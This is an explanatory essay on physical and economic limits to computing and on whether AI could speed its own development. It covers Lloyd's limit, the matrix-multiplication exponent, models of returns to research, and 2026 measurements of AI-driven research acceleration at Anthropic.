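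In 2000 the American physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer could run if it weighed one kilogram, filled one litre and had only the laws of physics to obey. To perform an operation, it has to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from the first. In quantum mechanics, the shortest time for such a change depends on the average energy *E* of the system, so the computer can perform at most this many operations per second:

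2*E*/*πħ*

Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each then runs proportionally slower. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly equivalent to 21 megatons of TNT. The limit for a kilogram is therefore about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee" of anyone reaching his limit. The figure assumes that a computer converts its entire mass to energy and uses all of it for logic. In an ordinary laptop, almost all of that energy stays locked up in the mass of the particles, and billions of electrons register a single bit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) restates the limit and adds that quantum computers already run at it if only the energy that drives their logic gates is counted. The gap to Lloyd's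 figure therefore comes mostly from how much energy a machine can use for logic. With one joule in its gates, a machine's limit is 6 × 10³³ operations per second, 17 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure.

Such a machine would also have to be almost completely reversible. If each of its operations erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off more heat than 4,000 Suns, even at Landauer's minimum.

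Physicists have also questioned the formula. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), many disputed a similar, earlier limit by Hans Bremermann before Lloyd returned to the question. Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) later gave a counterexample to the idea that energy alone limits speed. It describes quantum systems that carry out any number of operations in about the time the formula allows for flipping one bit.

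Jordan's machine starts in a quantum state spread over a long sequence of steps. As the calculation advances, each state overlaps heavily with the one before, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it performs. The timing of any single step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated and the steps stay in order. Idle steps at both ends of the sequence keep the machine from starting with part of the work already done.

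Jordan concludes that a limit on speed also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. His design needs at least one extra quantum bit for every step, so a one-litre machine could not run it indefinitely. Lloyd's figure is still a reasonable ceiling for conventional computers, but it is less absolute than it appears.

### A limit from the expansion of the universe

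Krauss and Starkman estimated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) how much computing anyone could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and if the dark energy driving the acceleration stays constant, sufficiently distant galaxies will move away too fast for any signal to cross the gap.

Krauss and Starkman imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines can reach only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon in time to send anything back. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. About 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or some 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, gets home. The horizon gives off faint radiation, whose temperature sets a minimum energy per bit. Dividing the energy that gets home by this minimum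 gives at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Computing where the matter is and sending home only the answers would yield about a sixth as many.

"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Starting from a single bit, it would take 399 doublings of 18 months each to reach the paper's limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed in total. A machine that starts at 10¹⁶ operations a second, processes one bit per operation and doubles its speed every 18 months would reach that limit after about 480 years. The starting point hardly matters, since a million such machines would reach it only 30 years sooner. The assumption that dark energy stays constant matters more. If dark energy grows stronger, the limit is much lower, and if it fades, the derivation no longer applies.

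### How many doublings are left?

According to Forethought's figures, AI chips drawing one kilowatt could do about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2025. The table shows how far this is from each limit on speed.

| Limit | Operations per second | Doublings away | Years, at two per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip designs, at one kilowatt | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.6 | 15 |
| Landauer's limit, at one kilowatt and room temperature | 3 × 10²² | 21.5 | 43 |
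| Lloyd's limit, with one joule in the gates | 6 × 10³³ | 59 | 118 |
| Lloyd's limit, with one kilogram of matter | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 115 | 230 |

If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, and the first took two years, all 115 would fit into four years. The last would take about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds, and light takes nearly 2,000 times as long as that to cross a proton.

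The schedule becomes impossible much earlier. The 27th doubling would take less than a second. By the 59th, about halfway to Lloyd's limit, a one-litre computer would be due for replacement before a signal travelling at the speed of light could cross its ten-centimetre width.

In *A computer to think about*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1985) joked about a similar machine. It takes one second for its first pass through a repeating program and doubles its speed on every pass, so it completes infinitely many passes in two seconds. A mathematician objects that this is a contradiction, because nobody can say what state the machine will be in just after the two seconds are up. A physicist replies that signals can't travel faster than light, so the machine has to halve its size whenever it doubles its speed. The contradiction then disappears, because the machine has shrunk to nothing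 after two seconds. A machine that started out ten centimetres wide would be the size of an atom after 30 halvings, with about two billionths of a second left.

A minimum generation time would therefore take effect long before the technology reached Lloyd's ceiling. If the minimum is a quarter of a year, the last 111 doublings take about 28 years, and if it is one day, the last 105 take three and a half months.

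Present chip designs, however, have fewer than eight doublings left, so they would reach their limit before a one-day floor had any effect. Lloyd's limit matters little to a test for a Singularity, because even the 21 doublings before Landauer's limit would make computers two million times as fast. The test depends more on whether engineers can replace today's chip designs, and how quickly.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

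A mathematical proof can establish exactly where a limit lies. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of a neural network's computation. In the textbook method, each of the *n*² entries in the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n* multiplications, for a total of *n*³. Researchers compare methods by this exponent and look for the lowest value that any method can get arbitrarily close to. The exponent can't be less than 2, because a computer has to produce all *n*² entries.

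In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that the exponent could be lower than 3. He divided each matrix into four blocks and combined them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though this required more additions. The same method works on the blocks inside each block, so each time *n* doubles, the number of multiplications rises sevenfold instead of eightfold. This lowers the exponent to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

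The blog post *Matrix Mult (you heard it here... third?)* (2011) gives the early records, and Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) gives the latest.

| Year | Lowest known exponent |
|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 |
| 1969 | 2.808 |
| 1978 | 2.796 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2014 | 2.3729 |
| 2024 | 2.371 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Extrapolating these values would have given a different answer at each date. By 1978 the exponent had fallen 0.012 in nine years, and at that pace it would have taken another 600 years to reach 2. At its average pace from Strassen's discovery to 1990, it would have reached 2 in about 2008. From 1990 to 2024 it fell by less than 0.005 and seemed to be levelling off near 2.37. The blog post *limits on matrix multiplication* (2018) asked whether the record at that time, 2.3728639, could be the best possible.

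Many researchers still expected the exponent to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions came down to a sense of how the world should be. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were extremely confident of 2, though he saw no strong argument either way. Those who expected 2 could also explain the long stall. The blog post *Barrier's for Matrx Mult Lower bound* (2015) reported that three researchers had proved that the method behind the recent records would never reach 2. The proof covered only that method, so another might do better.

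In late September 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices of complex numbers to below 2.258, and on 2 October it reached 9/4, or 2.25, with an argument based on how polynomials multiply. Maier reports that several mathematicians soon found their own proofs and extended the result to other number systems. Some of them also showed that this type of argument could not go below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no algorithm of any type can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

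The proof assumes that an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 exists and derives a contradiction. It uses networks whose junctions each handle at most three bits and that check whether a list contains any repeated entries. The assumed algorithm would make it possible to compress many such networks into a smaller one, repeatedly. But a separate theorem gives a minimum size for these networks, even when they share work across many lists. Repeated compression would take them below that minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

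OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that three proof checkers accepted it. The result rules out a construction that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted in September, which would have lowered the exponent to 2. The paper also contained a second limit that OpenAI had not announced, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed while reading it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Under this limit, any circuit of logic gates that checks a list for repeats needs more gates than any fixed multiple of the list's length, once the list is long enough.

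The earlier records could not show where the exponent would stop falling, because each came from an algorithm, which proves that an exponent is achievable but not that a lower one is impossible. The best results in the other direction showed only that at least about 2.5*n*² multiplications are needed, and the constant 2.5 does not affect the exponent. So for all anyone could prove in early 2026, the true value lay anywhere from 2 to 2.371. The best known exponent had levelled off near 2.37 because of the methods in use. The next method lowered it more than 25 times as far in a few weeks as it had fallen in the previous 34 years.

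A record that doesn't move can be just as misleading. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* samples. Aaronson notes that this step count had stood since the 1960s. On a chart, sixty years without progress would look like a limit. OpenAI improved slightly on the step count in October 2026, and in November proved that the number of steps needed grows roughly as *N* times the square root of log *N*. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, the multiplier on *N* falls from 20 to about 4.5.

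The theorem about matrices determines how the number of multiplications grows with matrix size, not how many are needed at a given size. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for every size, half of *n*^2.25 rounded up, which is only 12 for four-by-four matrices. Maier expects no effect on practical computing. Engineers can still make each multiplication cheaper, and a neural network can often work with approximate answers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

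### The room left in AI software

Nobody has a comparable theorem for AI as a whole. Forethought estimates how much more efficient training could become by comparing it with the human brain, which it estimates performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. In 2025, it assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If an operation is equally useful in both, better software could still make training 100,000 times more efficient, which is about 17 doublings. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than evolution found, might add another four to ten orders of magnitude. Forethought's estimate for the total is about 12 orders of magnitude.

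The comparison with the brain is the firmer part of this estimate. If the figure of 10²⁴ is about right, a brain already learns with that amount of computing, so the ceiling on efficiency can't be lower than the brain's efficiency. The distance between the two is mostly guesswork, and the range of six orders of magnitude amounts to 20 doublings. Efficiency may also be the wrong measure. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let present methods succeed at tasks where no program can reliably grade the answers.

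Forethought adds about six orders of magnitude for more efficient chips, and five for making more of them and running them on solar energy collected on Earth. The total is 23 orders, or about 76 doublings, and capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more orders. These figures describe how far AI could go if physics were the only limit. Forethought expects progress could slow much earlier, because of regulation or because each further improvement takes more research than the last.

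## Does each generation make the next one faster to build?

A technology can help to build its successor without making the successor arrive sooner. Toolmakers used each generation of machine tools to make the next, yet accuracy improved at a steady threefold per decade. Chips are a harder case because engineers design them on computers, so one might expect faster computers to make the next chips arrive sooner.

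### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed testing the strength of such a feedback loop by suddenly improving the technology, holding everything else fixed, and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He gives the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used money to make more money, but only once, so his income stays at $100,500. If he reinvested the payments instead, his savings would grow exponentially, and a windfall would permanently raise his income.

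Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel by imagining that its engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they couldn't learn how the machines worked. He guessed that neither change would matter much, because the engineers would still think at the same speed. Moore's law might have a doubling time of 17 or 19 months instead of 18.

The result is very different if the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. In our world the speed of computers, *s*, grows exponentially with time, *t*. In suitable units:

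*s* = *eᵗ*

Yudkowsky supposes that progress really depends on *y*, the amount of time the researchers experience. For people, *y* and *t* are the same, so the historical record can't tell us which one matters. Researchers who run on chips experience time at a rate proportional to the speed of the chips, which gives:

*dy/dt* = *s* = *eʸ*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. *y* becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. The speed *s* is 1/(*C* − *t*), which grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as in the standard equation with an exponent of 2. If speed doubles every 18 months of the researchers' time, the singularity comes after about 2.2 years.

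These researchers pass the test easily, because chips six doublings ahead would make everything they do 64 times as fast. Setbacks would also be shorter for everyone else. If a stall in chip progress took ten years of research to overcome, a civilisation running 64 times as fast would get through it in eight weeks, but the extra speed would not help it past a permanent limit.

Yudkowsky didn't consider this model realistic. In it, the researchers think faster but no better, and their robots and instruments have to speed up along with the chips. The economist Robin Hanson, in the comments, called the model "extremely stark" because it leaves out things that even the simplest growth models include. He added that several factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop with weak returns can stall.

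Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel, disputed Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers. The engineers used a great deal of computing power to simulate chips and check them for errors, and Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes physical experiments, many of which faster computers would not speed up. Intel might have produced many more designs, and stranger ones, without packing transistors more densely. So Yudkowsky's guess about Moore's law could be roughly right even if he underestimated how much the engineers depended on their computers.

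Jed also noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Better computers had kept the generation time from growing. A constant generation time therefore doesn't rule out a feedback loop; it shows only that any such loop is no stronger than whatever is slowing the work down.

### How much research Moore's law needs

Chipmakers also hired many more researchers. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how many it took to keep Moore's law going. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. For transistor counts, they took the growth rate as a constant 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. To measure effort, they added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average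 income of university-educated men. This converts the budget, including money for equipment, into the number of researchers it could have paid for.

That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, the increase that Thorstad cites against Bostrom. Since growth was no faster at the end, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* also gives results for other ways of counting. Including only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest is relevant to semiconductors reduces the fall to eightfold. A broader count raises it to 26-fold. Intel's figures alone would give 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

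The same pattern appears elsewhere. Research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Research on chips grew far less than the chips improved. At a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Bloom and his colleagues compare technologies by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology grows. The result is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Ideas about chips were becoming harder to find, but more slowly, relative to the progress made, than ideas in almost any other field in the study.

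### When AI researchers outpace the difficulty

That ratio is the *β* in Jones's model of research, which economists call semi-endogenous. Growth in the model comes from research, but it stays exponential only while the number of researchers keeps growing. The equation is:

*dA/dt* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* a constant for how productive each one is. As before, *λ* accounts for duplicated effort and *β* for used-up ideas. If *λ* is ¾, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.68. If the number of researchers is fixed and *β* is positive, growth is slower than exponential.

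To model AI doing the research, Ord replaces *L* with the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*. If *C* stays fixed, *A* then has the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*.

The same substitution works for AI researchers running on ever better chips with fixed software. If no effort is duplicated, the exponent is 1.8 with the chip industry's *β* of 0.2, and the model has a singularity. With the economy's *β* of 3.4, the exponent is −1.4, and progress slows sharply.

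Nobody knows the value of *λ*, but we can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* without it. The historical estimate of *β* is *λ* times the growth rate of research, divided by the growth rate of the technology, so *λ* cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research, and we can call it the return to research. It is above 1 exactly when the technology has grown faster than the research behind it. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the return is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

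*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of this return for software, most of them from Epoch AI. For computer vision, Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It estimated the growth of research by counting the people who published relevant papers. The table adds the figures for chips and the economy that follow from the work of Bloom and his colleagues. The last column assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever the technology does, and that they don't duplicate each other's work.

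| Technology | Return to research | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.3 | Over five times as long |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning from less data in video games | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
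| Transistors per chip | 5 | 43% shorter |

Of the software estimates, Eth and Davidson consider the one for computer vision the most relevant, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8 progress would slow down, and at 2.4 each doubling would take a third less time than the last. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, since an author may contribute a great deal or almost nothing.

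They then adjust the figure by judgement. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions, might double the return. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if AI does all the research but has no additional chips, and give a 30% to 60% chance that progress would then accelerate. The adjustments are as large as the differences being measured, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the return is above or below 1.

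A return below 1 could still bring very fast progress for a while. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in ten months. With a return of 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the equation reaches infinity in under three months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that such an equation gives a single date with no measure of its uncertainty, and doesn't account for a possible delay before anyone puts a new system to work.

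An older calculation relies on an assumption about returns that is easy to miss. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall imagines 30,000 researchers who create an AI that can do their jobs, then resign and let 30,000 copies of it replace them. Their former salaries pay for the computers. He assumes that hardware and software both improve at the rate of Moore's law, so after ten years the copies do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall calls this an upper bound on the speed of self-improvement. But he keeps the growth rate constant while the research workforce grows more than 160,000-fold, which amounts to assuming a return of exactly 1. With a higher return, growth would exceed his bound.

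### Does each doubling bring the same gain?

In these models, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the amount of research it does. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that more computing power has such a large effect. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another about twenty years later. The second upgrade was 4,000 times larger but felt about the same, because each upgrade doubled the computer's memory.

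The essay treats diminishing returns as a general rule. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points to a chess program's rating. A programmer can do noticeably more in two days than in one, but not noticeably more in 366 days than in 365. Each major advance in rockets took far more energy and labour than the one before. If AI follows the same rule, it needs exponentially growing resources to make steady progress, and a small group is very unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

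The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar argument in a 2018 blog post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. The best chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although both computers and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's rate of self-improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought such diminishing returns very plausible, and argued that anyone predicting an intelligence explosion has to explain why machine design would be different.

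In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an even weaker loop as one of several possibilities. An AI puts work *w* into improving itself and gets back log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the next return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

One reply is that better algorithms can achieve what faster computers can't. The first commenter on the 2010 essay gives the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977 as a factoring challenge. By one estimate, a computer doing a billion operations a second would need about 10¹⁵ years to factor it. Reducing that to one year through speed alone would take 50 doublings, or a century of Moore's law. Mathematicians found much better methods, and a team factored the number in 1994.

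The essay's own history of Go includes a jump of this kind. In the 1990s, some of the strongest programs relied on hand-written knowledge and played no better on faster computers. The steady curve, in which each doubling of computing power improved play, began only after programmers developed a method that chooses moves by playing out many random games.

The essay notes one large exception. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, producing a species that dominates the planet. The essay's explanation is that apes already had excellent vision, movement and social reasoning and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it made a huge difference. The essay predicted no such jump in AI because researchers were working on every ability at once. But AI systems are now very uneven in their abilities, and much of their recent progress has been on tasks whose answers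 a program can check. By the essay's reasoning, supplying a missing ability could therefore have a large effect.

The shape of the chess trend also depends on the scale. Felten's straight line in Elo, the standard rating system, is an exponential in playing strength, because Elo ratings are logarithms of strength. A player rated 100 points above another has odds of winning of about 1.78 to 1, which gives the 64% expected score that Felten mentions. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78 again, so a gain of 1,000 points multiplies them by more than 300.

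Neither scale measures how much a better system would contribute to research, so a straight line in chess ratings can't show whether each generation makes the next one faster to build. Eth and Davidson instead count a new ability as a doubling of the software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This is the right unit for studying a feedback loop, but it is hard to measure, and they admit that it isn't clearly defined until AI can do all the research.

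### The parts that don't speed up

Suppose a generation takes ten months, and one of those months is work nobody can speed up. The table shows what happens as the rest of the work gets faster.

| Speed-up of the other work | Length of a generation | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 months | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 months | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 1 month | 10 times |

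Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can't speed up, the whole can never be more than 1/*p* times as fast. As long as the bottleneck lasts, each generation takes at least some minimum time, here one month, which rules out a finite-time singularity.

How long a bottleneck lasts depends on what kind it is. If AI can do 95% of the tasks, people can move to the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort, as Eth and Davidson note. Amdahl's law also limits the overall speedup to 20 times, and duplicated effort would reduce it. A larger speedup requires AI that can do the remaining tasks, because running more copies of a system doesn't help with tasks it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models for treating greater efficiency and new abilities as the same thing.

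Waiting time is a different problem because extra workers can't shorten it. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives an example from physics, though for another purpose. In the first nuclear reactor in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't keep going without them. The reaction therefore doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if real improvement requires a training run of several months, the training runs will set the pace of progress, however quickly an AI can rewrite its own tools.

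Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they fit into eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also go into larger models. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company might cut the run to a third of its length and have a tenfold gain left for the model. These totals hold only if runs can keep getting shorter forever, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

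### Do AI researchers need more chips for experiments?

The main dispute is about computing power for experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. The software gains in the table came while computing power was also growing fast, so the extra chips may explain some of those gains. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers let them try something new. With a fixed stock of chips, those opportunities would run out.

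For example, the estimated return of 1.4 for computer vision means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.64 times as much research as the last. If research depends only on the number of AI researchers, doubling efficiency also doubles the rate of research, so each doubling takes 18% less time than the last. But if experiments matter as much as thinking, doubling the researchers with a fixed number of experiments multiplies the rate of research by only 1.41, and each doubling takes 16% longer than the last.

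Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If they can run twice as many, research doubles again and progress accelerates as before. AI researchers could also catch errors before a run, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Work on instructions and tools needs fewer large experiments.

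The best counterargument, which appears in one of their own footnotes, is that small experiments may stop being informative as models improve. A company working on a GPT-12-level model might learn little from training a GPT-3, however cheap that became, and might need experiments at the scale of a GPT-10. Cheaper training then wouldn't increase the number of useful experiments. The dispute depends on whether the cost of an informative experiment falls as fast as software improves, and the historical data can't separate this effect from the growth in chips.

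Yudkowsky's test for Intel would help here too. An AI company would get many more AI researchers but keep the same chips, and the test would measure how much sooner its next model arrived. Nobody has run that experiment cleanly, though measurements inside AI companies in 2026 come closer to it than publication counts do.

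## What do successive generations of AI models show so far?

The best-known forecast to go through AI models generation by generation is AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that uses each of its AI agents to speed up research on the next one. Each agent has a multiplier for how much it speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers improve AI algorithms as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI.

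| Agent | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| Agent-1, improved | End of 2026 | 2 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times |

AI 2027 describes what each agent can do and what still limits it. Agent-3 programs better than any person, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it, but research speeds up only fourfold because the copies have to wait for experiments. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and a superintelligent Agent-5 follows by the end of 2027. Agent-3 comes two months after Agent-2, but Agent-4 comes six months after Agent-3, so much of the acceleration comes from larger steps between generations rather than shorter gaps.

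Kokotajlo considered these dates uncertain, and his own median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario appeared. In December 2025 his group published the AI Futures Model, which calculates dates from each forecaster's assumptions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran the model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 assumptions and obtained a median date for superintelligence of mid-2030, about two and a half years later than in the scenario.

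### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase the previous month. The share was a few per cent before February 2025, when Anthropic released a coding agent. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

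Neither figure measures research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. In March 2026 it also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

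Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output. This is plausible under one standard economic formula, in which output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times the code doubles the output. But Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful now that machines write most of the lines, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with him.

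Anthropic also tests how well its models do research, and they do best when somebody else sets the goal. In one test, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so they don't carry over to real training runs.

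A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

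Anthropic also tested models' judgement during research. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a researcher's poor decisions, but they are far from matching the good ones.

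### How much faster is Anthropic progressing?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the feedback loop. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key people.

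The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. According to findings quoted in Zvi's commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

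Scores can rise faster for reasons other than the use of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Another possible cause is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival can't alone explain a further speed-up after October 2025, but later improvements to the same kind of training might. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that more productive researchers caused the jump in early 2026.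 He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was simply bigger.

Scores from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Zvi notes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend. However, outsiders cannot test those models, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

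The index mostly covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. The comparison could also overstate the recent speedup if earlier progress was greater than the figures showed, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These are serious reasons to doubt the size of the speedup but weaker reasons to doubt that it happened, because even the lower end of the confidence interval is a 50% increase.

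In informal polls in October, staff put their own productivity gain from Anthropic's best internal model far higher, at about 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the work as a whole might go only twice as fast, which would happen if AI made just over half of it 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

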